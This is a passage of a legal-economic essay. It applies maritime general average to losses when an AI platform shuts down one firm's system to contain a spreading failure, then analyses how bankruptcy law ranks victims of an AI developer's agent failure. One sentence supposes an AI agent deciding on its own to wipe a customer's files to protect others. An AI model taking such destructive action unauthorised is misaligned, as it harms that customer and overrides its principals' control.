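*The Law of General Average* (Anderlini and Teitelbaum, 2024) cites a similar rule from the Babylonian Talmud, under which members of a caravan shared the cost of buying off robbers according to the value of their possessions. Medieval sea codes carried the maritime rule across Europe. Some increasingly required the master to get the merchants' consent before throwing anything overboard, which was impractical in a storm.

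By the late nineteenth century, the leading maritime countries applied the rule in substantially different ways. Conferences at York in 1864 and Antwerp in 1877 produced a common set of rules. The Comité Maritime International (CMI), a body of national maritime law associations, now keeps them up to date. The current version dates from 2016. Berger (2024), in *Adjustment of general average in maritime transport*, notes a technical change to the provision on interest in 2022.

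These rules bind shipowners and cargo owners because their contracts adopt them, not because a treaty requires it. Companies in another industry could therefore adopt similar rules without waiting for a legislature.

### What counts as a sacrifice

General average applies under Rule A of the *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* only when someone intentionally and reasonably makes an extraordinary sacrifice or expenditure for the common safety, to save the property in a common maritime adventure from peril.

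"Extraordinary" excludes the ordinary costs and wear of a voyage. If a captain damages the engines while trying to refloat a grounded ship, the owners share the cost, provided the captain knowingly ran that risk for the common safety. If the ship is afloat, they never share the cost of damage from running the engines, however hard the captain ran them.

The rule on fires shows how strictly the word "intentionally" applies. The owners share the damage from water the crew uses to fight a fire, but not the damage from smoke or heat, so the owner of a soaked container receives contributions while the owner of a scorched one beside it receives nothing. The owners also don't share the cost of cutting away wreckage that an accident had already effectively destroyed, because cutting it away sacrifices nothing of value.

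Both the sacrifice and the amount claimed for it must be reasonable, and the claimant must prove that they are. CMI's guidelines for merchants and insurers (2022) suggest that there is no absolute standard and that reasonableness depends on the facts at the time and place.

The sacrifice must also be for the common safety, not for one party's benefit. The Digest describes a ship that lost its mast and rigging to lightning, put into Hippo for hasty repairs, then sailed to Ostia and delivered its cargo undamaged. The cargo owners owed nothing, because the money had gone into equipping the ship rather than preserving the cargo. The modern rules are more generous to shipowners. When a ship has to take refuge in a port, the cargo owners help pay for unloading and reloading, port charges and the crew's wages during repairs, but still not for repairing the accidental damage.

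A common adventure usually means one ship and its cargo, but Rule B extends it to vessels towing or pushing one another on commercial business. If all of them are in danger, the crew performs a general average act by disconnecting one to make the whole group safer. This is probably the closest thing in maritime law to cutting one company off from a shared computer system.

In American courts, the sacrifice must also have worked. The US Supreme Court in 1839 required a common and imminent peril, a voluntary sacrifice to avert it, and success in saving the other property. Rule A does not mention success, but the way adjusters value property has much the same effect.

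### Valuing the property and collecting the money

An average adjuster, a specialist whom the shipowner usually appoints, works out who owes what. The adjuster is supposed to be impartial, whoever pays the fee. In most countries the result is not binding, but CMI reports that the parties generally accept it unless they have a defence under their contract.

The adjuster first finds each party's contributory value, which determines its share. This is the value of the property when the voyage ends, less any damage. The value of cargo normally comes from the commercial invoice. If a merchant's goods survive the storm but sink in a later accident, they have no contributory value and the merchant pays nothing. The adjuster can leave out cargo that would cost more to include than it would contribute.

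The owner of the sacrificed property has to pay a share too. CMI gives the example of a ship and three cargoes, each worth 1,000, where the crew jettisons cargo B. If the other three owners compensated B in full, each would be left with about 667, while B would have lost nothing. The adjuster therefore counts B's compensation as part of B's contributory value, so each of the four bears 250 and ends up with 750.

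Money spent counts the same as property destroyed. In another of CMI's examples, a ship runs aground, and the sacrifices and expenses come to $2.1 million on contributory values of $21 million, a rate of 10 percent. The shipowner has incurred $1.5 million of this, mostly for tugs, but owes a share of only $700,000, so the cargo owners pay the shipowner the remaining $800,000.

All of this takes a long time, and merchants want their goods. The shipowner has a lien, a right to keep the cargo until its owner pays. But as ITIC's *Security Collections under General Average* points out, nobody can calculate the contribution at delivery, so shipowners use the lien to get security instead of payment. The cargo owner signs a bond promising to pay whatever is found to be due, and an insurer guarantees it. An uninsured owner puts down a cash deposit, which the adjuster must keep in a separate account.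 Collecting security from every cargo owner takes time and money, and the shipping association BIMCO drafted its *Average Bond Clause 2018* to reduce both.

The rules also prevent an owner from stalling. An owner who has not supplied a value within twelve months of the end of the voyage must accept the adjuster's estimate unless it is manifestly wrong.

### The losses that Rule C leaves out

Rule C covers only the direct consequences of the sacrifice, and excludes losses from delay, the loss of a market and every other indirect loss. If a merchant's Christmas toys arrive in January because the ship spent a month in a port of refuge, the merchant cannot claim for the missed sales. The crew's wages and port charges during such a stay are an exception, because a more specific rule allows them.

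Rule C also excludes damage to the environment and the consequences of any pollutant escaping from the ship or cargo. The cost of measures to prevent pollution can sometimes count as general average, for instance if a port requires them before letting the ship in.

General average can leave out most of the harm from an accident. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and brought it down, killing six workers. The ship's owner declared general average three weeks later. Freeing the ship from the wreckage was an extraordinary expense that benefited both ship and cargo, so the cargo owners could be asked to share it. The deaths and the loss of the bridge were much greater harms, but they came from the accident and not from any sacrifice, so general average did not compensate the victims.

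### When somebody was at fault

Under Rule D, the adjuster works out each party's share of the loss even if one party's fault created the emergency, and the others keep any claims and defences they have against that party. A cargo owner who has signed a bond has promised to pay only what is "properly and legally due", and according to CMI may have grounds to refuse if the shipowner's breach of contract caused the emergency.

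The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground in May 2011 after leaving the marked channel on her way out of Xiamen, China. Offshore Energy's *AAA Chair* reported that most of the cargo owners contributed to the costly salvage, but a minority refused, arguing that the shipowner was to blame. In 2021, after a ten-year dispute, the UK Supreme Court agreed with the minority. According to Splash247's *AI and automated ships pose new challenges in casualty liability*, the court held that a defective passage plan (the crew's plan of the route) makes a ship unseaworthy.

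American law starts from a less favourable position for shipowners. An 1893 act of Congress relieved owners of liability for their crews' mistakes in navigation if they had taken care to make the ship seaworthy. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *The Irrawaddy* (1898), an owner whose master had negligently stranded the ship argued that, because of the act, the cargo owners should contribute to what the owner had sacrificed to save the ship. The court rejected the argument, holding that the act shielded the owner from liability for the crew's negligence without creating a right to collect money from the cargo owners.

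Shipowners responded by putting a clause in their contracts that required cargo owners to contribute anyway, and the court upheld it in *The Jason* (1912). The modern version, BIMCO's *New Jason Clause*, applies "whether due to negligence or not", as long as the carrier isn't legally responsible for what happened. Standard Club, which insures shipowners, warns that a negligent shipowner still can't get a contribution from cargo owners under American law without the clause. Including it makes the position much the same as in England.

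If nobody was negligent or in breach of contract, these differences do not matter and the shares stand. General average can therefore settle some residual losses completely, without a trial about what a reasonable person would have done.

### Four firms on one AI platform

No published work appears to propose general average for losses from AI, and the application that follows is the author's own. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which reviews ways to transfer the risk of AI agents, mentions liability rules, indemnities, public backstops and mutual pools, but not general average. The closest discussion is about AI on ships. Nigel Teare, the judge who first tried the *Libra* case, has warned that automated ships will raise hard questions about who is liable for maritime accidents.

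Suppose four firms run their operations on one AI platform, and a failure starts to spread through it. The firms have $100 million, $60 million, $30 million and $10 million at risk. The platform shuts down the third firm's operations to stop the failure, which costs that firm $20 million and saves everything else. Each firm's share is

share = sacrifice × own contributory value ÷ total contributory value

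The contributory values add up to $200 million, so the rate is $20 million ÷ $200 million, or 10 percent.

| Firm | At risk | Direct loss | Share of the sacrifice | Left with afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $0 | $10 million | $90 million |
| Second | $60 million | $0 | $6 million | $54 million |
| Third | $30 million | $20 million | $3 million | $27 million |
| Fourth | $10 million | $0 | $1 million | $9 million |

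The third firm gets credit for its $20 million loss and owes a $3 million share, so it receives a net $17 million from the others. All four firms end up with 90 percent of what they had at risk. The third firm's contributory value is still $30 million because the adjuster adds its $20 million in compensation to the $10 million that survived, as in CMI's example.

The result depends heavily on what survives. If the first firm lost its entire $100 million to an unrelated failure before the emergency was over, it would contribute nothing. The total would fall to $100 million, the rate would double to 20 percent, and the third firm would receive $14 million instead of $17 million.

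Each party's share also depends on who contributes. At sea, the shipowner contributes along with the cargo owners, and by the same reasoning an AI platform should contribute too. If the platform had $50 million of its own property at risk, the total would be $250 million and the rate 8 percent. The platform would pay $4 million and the first firm $8 million. A platform drafting its own terms of service would be tempted to exempt itself, and its customers should object if it does.

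### Whether firms would report their values honestly

So far we have assumed that everybody knows what each firm had at risk. In practice the platform would probably have to ask, and a firm might prefer not to give the true figure.

Suppose the second firm reports $40 million instead of $60 million, while the others report honestly. If the platform shuts down the third firm, the second firm's share falls from $6 million to about $4.4 million, and the others cover the difference of about $1.6 million. But if the platform has to sacrifice the second firm's operations instead, and the firm loses all $60 million, it is left with $42 million after an honest report and only about $31 million after the low one. If these were the only two possibilities, and the firm's report did not affect which one happened, a firm that cared only about its average result would underreport whenever it thought its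 chance of being sacrificed was below one in eight. A more cautious firm would underreport only if the chance were lower still.

Earlier economists had shown that general average gives a ship's master a reason to jettison the cargo that is worth least for its weight, if the master knows what everything is worth. Anderlini and Teitelbaum study what happens when only the owners know. Their model works like this:

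1. Each owner ships one box, and all the boxes weigh the same. An owner knows the true value t of his or her own box, but not the values of the others.
2. Each owner declares a value v, which may be true or false.
3. In an emergency, chance determines how many boxes have to go. The master throws them overboard in order of declared value, cheapest first.
4. Everyone contributes the same proportion P of the value they declared, where P is the declared value of the jettisoned boxes divided by the declared value of all the boxes.

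An owner whose box goes overboard receives its declared value and pays a contribution, ending up with

v − vP

An owner whose box stays aboard keeps its true value and pays a contribution, ending up with

t − vP

Declaring a higher value makes the box less likely to go overboard and increases the compensation if it does, but it also increases the owner's contribution.

Suppose first that the owners maximise expected utility, meaning that each chooses the declaration that gives the highest average satisfaction across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The master can keep the loss as small as possible without knowing the true values, as long as the declared values put the boxes in the right order. To guarantee that order whatever the boxes are worth, every owner has to use the same rule for turning a true value into a declared one. If one owner would declare 50 for a box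 worth 40 and another would declare 35 for an equally valuable box, the second owner's box could be thrown overboard first even if it were worth slightly more.

Owners with different attitudes to risk will not all choose the same rule because, as with the second firm, each owner's choice depends on how cautious it is. So there is no equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no owner would want to change alone, in which the order is reliably right. If the order isn't reliable, the declarations can't all be true either. The master will sometimes throw away a valuable box and keep a cheap one. That is inefficient in the economist's sense, because another outcome would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off.

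Even if all the owners declare their values truthfully, dividing the loss in proportion to value is efficient only if they have essentially the same utility function and it has constant relative risk aversion. This means that a person's attitude to risking a given percentage of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. If some owners are more risk-averse than others, they would pay the others to take on more of the risk, but a fixed proportional rule prevents that trade.

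Anderlini and Teitelbaum get the opposite result if each owner picks the declaration whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Contributions are highest when everyone else has declared the same value and all the boxes but one have to be sacrificed. With N boxes, P is then (N − 1) ÷ N, or three quarters for four boxes.

Take an owner with a box worth $30 million on a ship with four boxes:

| Declared value | Worst case | Left with |
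|---|---|---|
| $20 million | The box goes overboard | $20 million − $15 million = $5 million |
| $30 million | The same either way | $30 million − $22.5 million = $7.5 million |
| $40 million | The box stays aboard | $30 million − $30 million = $0 |

An owner who understates a box's value risks getting too little if it is thrown overboard, while one who overstates it risks paying too much if it is kept. Declaring the true value gives the best worst case, so every owner does so, and the master can throw out the cheapest boxes. The division of the loss is also efficient. These owners care only about the worst case, and in that case the rule distributes everything that is left, so one owner can gain only if another loses.

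Anderlini and Teitelbaum think it may be reasonable for an owner to reason this way when voyages differ so much that he cannot credibly estimate the odds of disaster. They also suggest that the rule's survival across many centuries and cultures may be evidence that owners do reason this way. That evidence is fairly weak, because the rule could have survived for other reasons, such as adjusters' ability to check invoices. Under Rule XIX, an owner who understated the value of goods at shipment is compensated on the declared value but pays on the real one. Anderlini and Teitelbaum set this penalty aside because, in their model, only the owner knows the real value, so nobody can apply it. That assumption is less accurate for goods with an invoice.

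Worst-case reasoning seems plausible for AI while failures are new and nobody can estimate their odds well. It seems less plausible for a firm that reports its values every quarter, sees that shutdowns are rare, and notices that understating its values saves money. More customers would not necessarily help. Members of a mutual fire insurance scheme in Andorra also declare the value of their own property, and theory predicts that they will be nearly honest once there are enough of them. But the declared value of a house doesn't affect whether it burns, while the master in the model uses declared values to choose which boxes to sacrifice. In that model, no order of sacrifice can reliably produce honest declarations, however many owners there are.

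A platform could avoid much of this problem by taking values from audited accounts, or by choosing what to shut down on technical grounds alone. The drawback of the second approach is that the firm that is technically easiest to cut off may also have the most to lose.

### Containing a failure among connected firms

General average fits AI best when somebody deliberately shuts down, isolates or wipes one firm's system to protect others connected to it. Such cases could become important. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that single points of failure among AI agents create the conditions for heavy-tailed losses, in which a few very large events account for much of the total. When a hundred firms depend on one model, a flaw in it can endanger all of them, and the cheapest way to stop the damage may be to shut down one firm's system. Without a rule for sharing the loss, that firm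 would have good reason to resist the shutdown while the failure spread.

The firms would have to agree to the rule beforehand, presumably in the platform's terms of service, which would also avoid the medieval problem of seeking consent during a storm. It is much less clear that they share a common adventure. Merchants with cargo in the same hull know that it will probably sink together, but customers of an AI platform may not know each other or face the same danger. A firm that uses the model only to draft letters is less exposed to a runaway payment agent than a bank is. A firm should be included only if the failure could have spread to its property through a connection that existed at the time, not merely because it bought from the same supplier, and only the property the failure could have reached should count.

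Even then, the firms would argue about probabilities. The first firm in the example might say that its $100 million had only a 50 percent chance of being hit. General average at sea charges all the property in the adventure at the same rate, whatever its risk. An AI version could count the first firm's property at half its value, which would reduce the total to $150 million and the first firm's share to about $6.7 million, while raising the second firm's share from $6 million to $8 million. This seems fairer, but an adjuster would have to estimate how a failure would have spread if nobody had stopped it, whereas a shipping adjuster needs little more than invoices and a survey.

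The exclusions in Rule C of the York-Antwerp Rules would be a bigger obstacle. When a platform shuts a firm down, much of the loss is likely to be lost business, which Rule C excludes as a delay or indirect loss. If $15 million of the third firm's $20 million loss were missed sales, the four firms would share only $5 million, and the third firm would bear the rest alone. An AI agreement would have to cover lost business to be of much use, but lost business is harder to value than cargo.

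It would also need some way to collect. A shipowner can hold cargo at the dock, but an AI platform can usually withhold only its customers' data and access, and doing so after an emergency could cause more damage than the original failure. Deposits or insurers' guarantees arranged in advance would work better. Otherwise, if the second firm refused to pay its $6 million, the third firm would get only $11 million and have to sue for the rest.

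A smaller problem is whether an automatic shutdown is done "intentionally". If engineers have set a system to isolate any firm whose agent starts behaving dangerously, it makes sense to treat the shutdown as their choice, made in advance. If an AI agent decides for itself to wipe one customer's files to protect the rest, it is harder to say whether anyone intended the sacrifice, and the contract would need to settle this.

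### Accidents, outsiders, injuries and failed rescues

In the $120 million agent failure, there is nothing to share under general average, because the records and money were lost to a malfunction and nobody chose to sacrifice them. If the developer had stopped the failure halfway by wiping one deployer's system at a cost of $5 million, the deployers whose systems this protected could share the $5 million. The losses that the malfunction had already caused would stay with those who suffered them.

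General average does not cover outsiders either. It divides losses among people who put property into a common venture, and the outsiders in the example put in nothing. It would be hard to justify making them contribute whenever a shutdown happened to protect them, since they never agreed to the arrangement. If a platform deliberately damaged an outsider's property to save its customers' property, the case would be closer to private necessity, the doctrine behind the American case *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, than to general average.

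The rule cannot deal with injuries to people because it requires a market value for everything at stake. The Roman jurists said that nobody could put a price on the free persons aboard, but they did treat slaves as property. So did the owners of the British slave ship *Zong*, whose crew threw more than 130 enslaved Africans into the sea in 1781. The owners claimed on their insurance for lost cargo, saying that water had run short. If an AI platform shut down a hospital's system to protect a group of retailers, it could injure patients, and contributory values should not determine whether that was acceptable or what the patients should receive.

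Finally, general average provides no compensation if the sacrifice saves nothing. The Digest required contributions only if the ship was saved. If it sank, each merchant kept whatever he could rescue of his own property. There was an exception if the jettison had brought the ship through the storm and it sank later somewhere else. Merchants who then recovered their goods with the help of divers still had to contribute. In the four-firm case, if the failure spread anyway and destroyed everything the other firms had, the third firm would have lost $20 million and would have nobody to collect from.

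## How bankruptcy law ranks injured people

If the developer in the example had to pay for the $120 million failure, it would probably go bankrupt, and a court would divide its $60 million in assets among the victims, its lender and its suppliers.

Bankruptcy law ranks only claims that other laws have created. The US Supreme Court held in *Butner v. United States* (1979), a dispute over the rent from mortgaged land, that state law normally determines what rights people bring into a bankruptcy. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, treat this as a foundation of insolvency law generally. On this principle, people should get what they were already entitled to unless there is a strong reason to give them something else.

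If negligence were still the only basis for liability, the victims in the example would therefore have no claim in the bankruptcy, and giving injured people a higher rank would not help them. The lender would take its $30 million, the proceedings might cost $5 million, and the suppliers would share the remaining $25 million, or 83 cents for each dollar they were owed. The analysis below assumes that a statute has made the developer strictly liable for all $120 million.

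### The American order of payment

An American bankruptcy court pays creditors in roughly this order:

1. Secured creditors, out of their own collateral.
2. The administrative costs of the bankruptcy.
3. Other claims to which Congress has given priority.
4. Unsecured creditors, pro rata.
5. Shareholders, if anything remains.

A secured creditor is protected only up to the value of its collateral. If the debt is larger, the U.S. Code (2023) treats the rest as an unsecured claim. A lender that is owed $30 million and holds collateral worth $12 million has a secured claim for $12 million and an unsecured claim for $18 million.

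Administrative costs include lawyers' fees, the expense of running the business during the case, and sometimes damages. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a receiver's carelessness caused a fire at the bankrupt Philadelphia company he was running, and it spread to the neighbours. The Supreme Court ranked the neighbours' losses as administrative costs. Someone harmed by a developer's AI agent during the bankruptcy might therefore rank ahead of someone harmed by the same agent a week before the bankruptcy began.

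The U.S. Code's *Priorities* section ranks certain claims above those of other unsecured creditors, including unpaid wages (up to $17,150 per worker), customers' deposits and many taxes. It also gives priority to claims for deaths and injuries caused by a debtor's drunk driving, but not to injury claims in general. Other injured people share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors who have no priority.

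Sharing pro rata is meant to prevent creditors from racing to seize assets, which might break up a business that was worth more whole. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez summarise the law professor Thomas Jackson's argument that creditors who didn't know whether they would win such a race would agree to share instead. That is a reasonable account of lenders and suppliers, who chose to deal with the company. The outsiders made no such choice, and we don't know what they would have agreed to.

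Once a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay generally stops its creditors from suing it or seizing its property. An outsider halfway to trial would have to stop and file a claim with the bankruptcy court, which can estimate the claim's value if a full trial would take too long. The stay normally protects only the bankrupt company, so the outsider could still sue a careless deployer.

### Selling the business "free and clear"

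The developer's business may be worth more sold whole than in parts. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's interests in them. The buyer gets the assets, and the court distributes the proceeds in the usual order. Character.AI has proposed to sell "all or substantially all" of its assets this way, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

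Outside bankruptcy, a buyer who continues a business can sometimes inherit its liabilities. Many state courts have held that a buyer who keeps making a product is liable for injuries from the seller's earlier units. A bankruptcy sale under section 363 can cut off such claims. The statute refers only to an "interest" in the property, which doesn't obviously include a claim for damages. But in 2003 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia read the word broadly and let American Airlines buy TWA's assets free of discrimination claims against TWA.

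If a buyer paid $60 million for the developer in the example, it could immediately run the same agent and owe the outsiders nothing for harm the agent had already caused. The usual justification is that nobody would pay $60 million for a business that came with $120 million in claims, so selling it free of those claims raises more for all the creditors. But the lender takes the first $30 million of the price. If the business was worth $200 million three years later, the outsiders would get none of the increase.

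A bankruptcy sale does not block every claim against the buyer. People can lose their claims only if they had a fair chance to object. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York let owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches sue the company that had bought the business, because nobody had properly told them about the sale. In 2012 a lower court there allowed a claim by a driver who was hurt years after a sale in a truck built before it. Somebody harmed next year by a flaw that an agent put into software this year could make a similar argument. If the buyer caused new harm by running the agent itself, the sale order would not be a defence.

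Buccola and Macey propose in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem* (2021) that tort claims should survive bankruptcy. They argue that Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a company, puts tort victims behind lenders only because, by convention, assets emerge free of old debts. If the claims survived, a buyer would subtract them from its offer, and the lender would get less. But in the example, the outsiders' claims alone exceed the value of the business, so a buyer would offer nothing unless the outsiders first agreed to accept less.

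### Countries and industries that treat injury claims differently

Most countries treat tort claims as ordinary unsecured claims. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez name Spain as an exception. Spanish law gives a privilege to claims for non-contractual liability. Devesa's *Which claims are paid first in insolvency proceedings* explains that these are paid before ordinary claims. Claims for death and personal injury rank higher still, alongside the costs of the proceedings. Neither kind ranks ahead of a lender's right to its collateral.

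The outsiders in the example lost records and money, so they would have the lower of the two Spanish privileges. They would still rank ahead of the suppliers and deployers, whose claims arise from contracts, but American law does not give outsiders that priority.

China may go further for bodily injury. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025) reported that a draft revision of the Chinese bankruptcy law put compensation for personal injury first in its new order of claims. Such compensation may no longer come first, because the second draft, which lawmakers began reviewing in August, adjusted the order again, according to Yicai's *企业破产法修订草案二审稿* (2026).

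The United States has its own exception, which covers railways. Under a provision reproduced by FindLaw, a railway reorganising in bankruptcy must pay claims for injury or death from its operations as administrative costs, even if the accident happened before the bankruptcy. Congress could write a similar rule for AI developers. If it copied the words "personal injury", however, the rule would help a patient hurt by a medical agent but not the outsiders in the example.

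### What the outsiders would receive

Suppose the lender's collateral is worth exactly the $30 million it is owed, the bankruptcy costs $5 million, and there are no unpaid wages or taxes. That leaves $25 million for $150 million of unsecured claims: $80 million from outsiders, $40 million from deployers and $30 million from suppliers. Each gets

$25 million ÷ $150 million = 16.7 cents on the dollar

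If the outsiders ranked ahead of the other unsecured creditors, as they would in Spain, they would share the whole $25 million and receive 31.25 cents on the dollar. If they also ranked ahead of the lender, they would share $55 million and receive 68.75 cents on the dollar.

| Millions of dollars | Present US order | Outsiders ahead of other unsecured creditors | Outsiders ahead of the lender too |
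|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lender (owed 30) | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Outsiders (owed 80) | 13.3 | 25 | 55 |
| Deployers (owed 40) | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppliers (owed 30) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders' payout per dollar | 16.7 cents | 31.25 cents | 68.75 cents |

Even the most generous ranking leaves the outsiders $25 million short and the deployers with nothing, although the same failure harmed both groups. The argument for ranking deployers lower is that they could have negotiated a warranty, asked for a discount or bought from someone else. That is reasonable for a bank but less convincing for a dentist who clicked "I agree". If the deployers shared the outsiders' rank, both groups would get 20.8 cents on the dollar if they ranked behind the lender, or 45.8 cents if they ranked ahead of it.

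### The case for moving victims up

Baird notes in *The Importance of Priority* that American judges have long thought a secured lender shouldn't be able to take everything, even if it has done nothing improper. Tort victims and unpaid workers seem to have a better moral claim than the lender once the money has run out, but most of the academic argument is about what happens before then.

If the lender in the example had no collateral, all the creditors would share $55 million, the lender would get $9.2 million, and the outsiders would get $24.4 million. Taking collateral moves about $11 million from the outsiders to the lender. The suppliers also lose, but they can charge the developer more to make up for the risk. The outsiders can't, because they don't know they will ever have anything to do with the developer.

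In *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, Bebchuk and Fried (1996) argued that this distorts the bargain between companies and their lenders. A company can borrow more cheaply by offering collateral, partly because people who aren't party to the loan bear some of the risk. This gives the company reason to use too much secured debt and take too little care. Bebchuk and Fried therefore proposed giving secured loans only partial priority.

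In one version, a fixed fraction of every secured loan would rank as unsecured. If the fraction were a quarter, the lender in the example would take $22.5 million from its collateral and claim the other $7.5 million alongside everyone else. The unsecured creditors would get 20.6 cents on the dollar instead of 16.7, a modest gain for the victims. England has a similar rule. When a lender's security covers a company's changing stock of assets, a liquidator usually has to set aside part of the proceeds for unsecured creditors, up to £800,000.

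Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, would go further and rank tort victims ahead of secured lenders. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* (1996) describes secured debt as one of several ways a company can make itself judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Another is to have a different company own the assets. White's *Corporate judgment proofing* recounts LoPucki's comparison of such businesses to poker players who put no chips in the pot, but disputes that American businesses were making themselves judgment-proof.

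### Dearer credit and lenders who watch

The usual objection is that lenders would charge more. If the outsiders ranked ahead of it, the lender in the example would lose its whole $30 million whenever the agent failed, which is one year in four. Ignoring ordinary interest, it would have to charge $10 million a year to break even, because it would collect the resulting $40 million in only three years out of four. Some developers could not afford that, and others would find nobody willing to lend. Lenders can also ask for more collateral. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez cite a study in which French banks, which ranked lower in bankruptcy than German or British banks, demanded more collateral when they made loans.

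But the reform is partly meant to make borrowing more expensive. The $10 million, paid three years in four, averages $7.5 million a year, which equals the expected loss the lender would take over from people who had been bearing it without being paid.

Che and Spier (2008) raise a better objection in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*. They found that, for a given amount of borrowing, a company takes more care if its lender ranks ahead of the victims. The example shows how this can happen. The developer's owners get nothing if the agent fails, whoever ranks first. But if the lender ranks behind the victims and charges an extra $10 million as a result, the owners have $10 million less in a year when nothing goes wrong. They then have less to lose from a failure and less reason to prevent one.

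This depends on what the lender can verify. Suppose a new safeguard costs $5 million a year and reduces the chance of failure from one in four to one in twelve. If the lender could verify this, it would cut its charge from $10 million to about $2.7 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard for the saving alone. Otherwise, the lender would charge $10 million with or without the safeguard.

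Che and Spier also found that companies borrow too much when lenders rank first. They prefer to cap the amount of debt that ranks ahead of victims and to rank any further borrowing behind them. With a cap of $10 million, the outsiders in the example would get $45 million, or 56 cents on the dollar. Somebody would still have to choose the cap, and a sensible limit for a software company might be unreasonable for one that owns data centres.

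Defenders of secured credit also say it benefits everyone by bringing in cash and making bankruptcy less likely. Mooney, in *Judgment proofing, bankruptcy policy, and the dark side of tort liability*, agrees with Steven Schwarcz that companies are unlikely to make themselves judgment-proof through arm's-length deals. A company that borrows $30 million against its equipment gains $30 million in cash. But if it spends that cash on training a model that turns out badly, the money is no longer there for victims to collect.

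Secured lenders may also monitor the borrower and limit its risks, though Bebchuk and Fried replied that such lenders tend to watch the collateral, not the company. A lender with a first claim on a warehouse full of chips wants to know that the chips are still there and what they would sell for. It has little reason to ask whether the borrower's AI agent might delete a stranger's records, but it would have a strong reason if the stranger's claim ranked ahead of its own.

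Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would still pay secured creditors first by default, with limited exceptions for people who cannot protect themselves. They see priority for tort victims as second best, for cases where insurance or other protection is missing. That seems right for the example, where the outsiders would go unpaid for nearly a third of their loss even if they ranked first.

### Making the shareholders pay

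Reordering the creditors only divides the same $60 million differently. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), proposed getting more money from shareholders, who at present can lose only what they paid for their shares. Shareholders would cover any tort damages the company could not pay, in proportion to their holdings. Contract creditors, such as banks and suppliers, would still have no claim on the shareholders.

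In the example, the outsiders receive $13.3 million under the present ranking and are owed another $66.7 million. A shareholder with 10 percent of the shares would owe $6.67 million, and one with a hundred-thousandth would owe $667. Neither would owe more if another shareholder couldn't pay. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that under this rule tort victims should rank lower in bankruptcy than they do now, since the victims could collect from the shareholders.

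The rule would most affect companies that put a dangerous business in a small subsidiary. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies had done this to protect the rest of their assets. They also cite a study that found unusually many small firms entering hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, although it did not show how many were subsidiaries. Under their rule, the parent would pay as the sole shareholder. Closing the subsidiary early would also protect the parent less than it does under state laws, which commonly let people pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves, and only for what those shareholders received from it.

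Trusts pay many asbestos victims only a fraction of their claims. These victims are one answer to Schley, who calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are.

Collection is a more serious problem. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that state courts would often lack jurisdiction over shareholders elsewhere, so the rule would need a federal statute. Joseph Grundfest argued that investors would use the capital markets to get around it. Shares might, for example, end up with investors whom American courts cannot easily reach. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that pro rata liability could require thousands of lawsuits. He would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, which would usually take one lawsuit. His rule would need adapting for harm that was nobody's fault, perhaps by holding liable whoever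 controlled the company when it released the model.

### Developers without much to seize

These arguments were first made about companies with factories and oil tankers. An AI developer's value may lie mostly in its models, its staff and the computers it rents from a cloud provider. When the developer goes bankrupt, the cloud provider keeps the computers, and a competitor can hire the engineers without paying the creditors anything.

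Renting hardware, even for ordinary business reasons, has much the same effect as LoPucki's strategy of letting another company own the assets. The hardware's owner may also do the borrowing. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. Ranking a developer's victims ahead of its lenders would give the victims no claim on those chips.

The model itself can be collateral, but the failure that injures people may also sharply reduce its value. Suppose the lender's $30 million of collateral is the agent, and the failure reduces its value to $12 million. The lender then has an unsecured claim for $18 million, and the outsiders' payout under the present order falls only a little, from 16.7 cents to 14.9. Ranking ahead of the lender would help the outsiders less than before, because their payout under that order falls from 68.75 cents to 46.25.

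Keeping the business running for a buyer is also expensive, because the developer would have to keep paying for computing power during the case. Those payments are administrative costs, and every additional $1.5 million of them reduces what unsecured creditors recover by one cent for each dollar they are owed.

The objection about more expensive credit is weaker for a developer that has raised most of its money by selling shares, since it has few lenders to deter. The argument that lenders supervise their borrowers is weaker for any AI developer. A bank can inspect a factory's boilers or hire an expert to do it. It will struggle to judge an AI model when even the developer can't reliably predict what the model will do, and if the bank can't recognise good safeguards, it can't reward them with a lower interest rate.

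Shareholder liability would make more money available to the outsiders, particularly if a rich technology company owned the developer. But AI start-ups often pay their staff partly in shares. An engineer who owned 0.1% of the developer in the example would owe the outsiders about $67,000 for a failure that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would need an exemption for such employees, or developers would have to pay them in cash instead of shares.

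## What injured people have received from insolvent companies

Under American law, the outsiders in the example would receive 16.7 cents on the dollar, but only if all of them have discovered their losses by the time the court divides the money. In many real bankruptcies, some injured people don't yet know they are injured. Asbestos companies have dealt with this problem the longest. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 raised some of the same problems for an AI company.

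### How an asbestos trust works

Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres. When Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, thousands of people were already suing it, and many more would fall ill later. The court could not reasonably cancel the claims of people who still felt well, but nobody would invest in the company if its liability to those people had no known limit.

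The lawyers' answer was a trust that would take over the company's asbestos liabilities and pay victims as they fell ill. In 1994 Congress wrote a version of this into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code, which covers only asbestos. The main steps are these:

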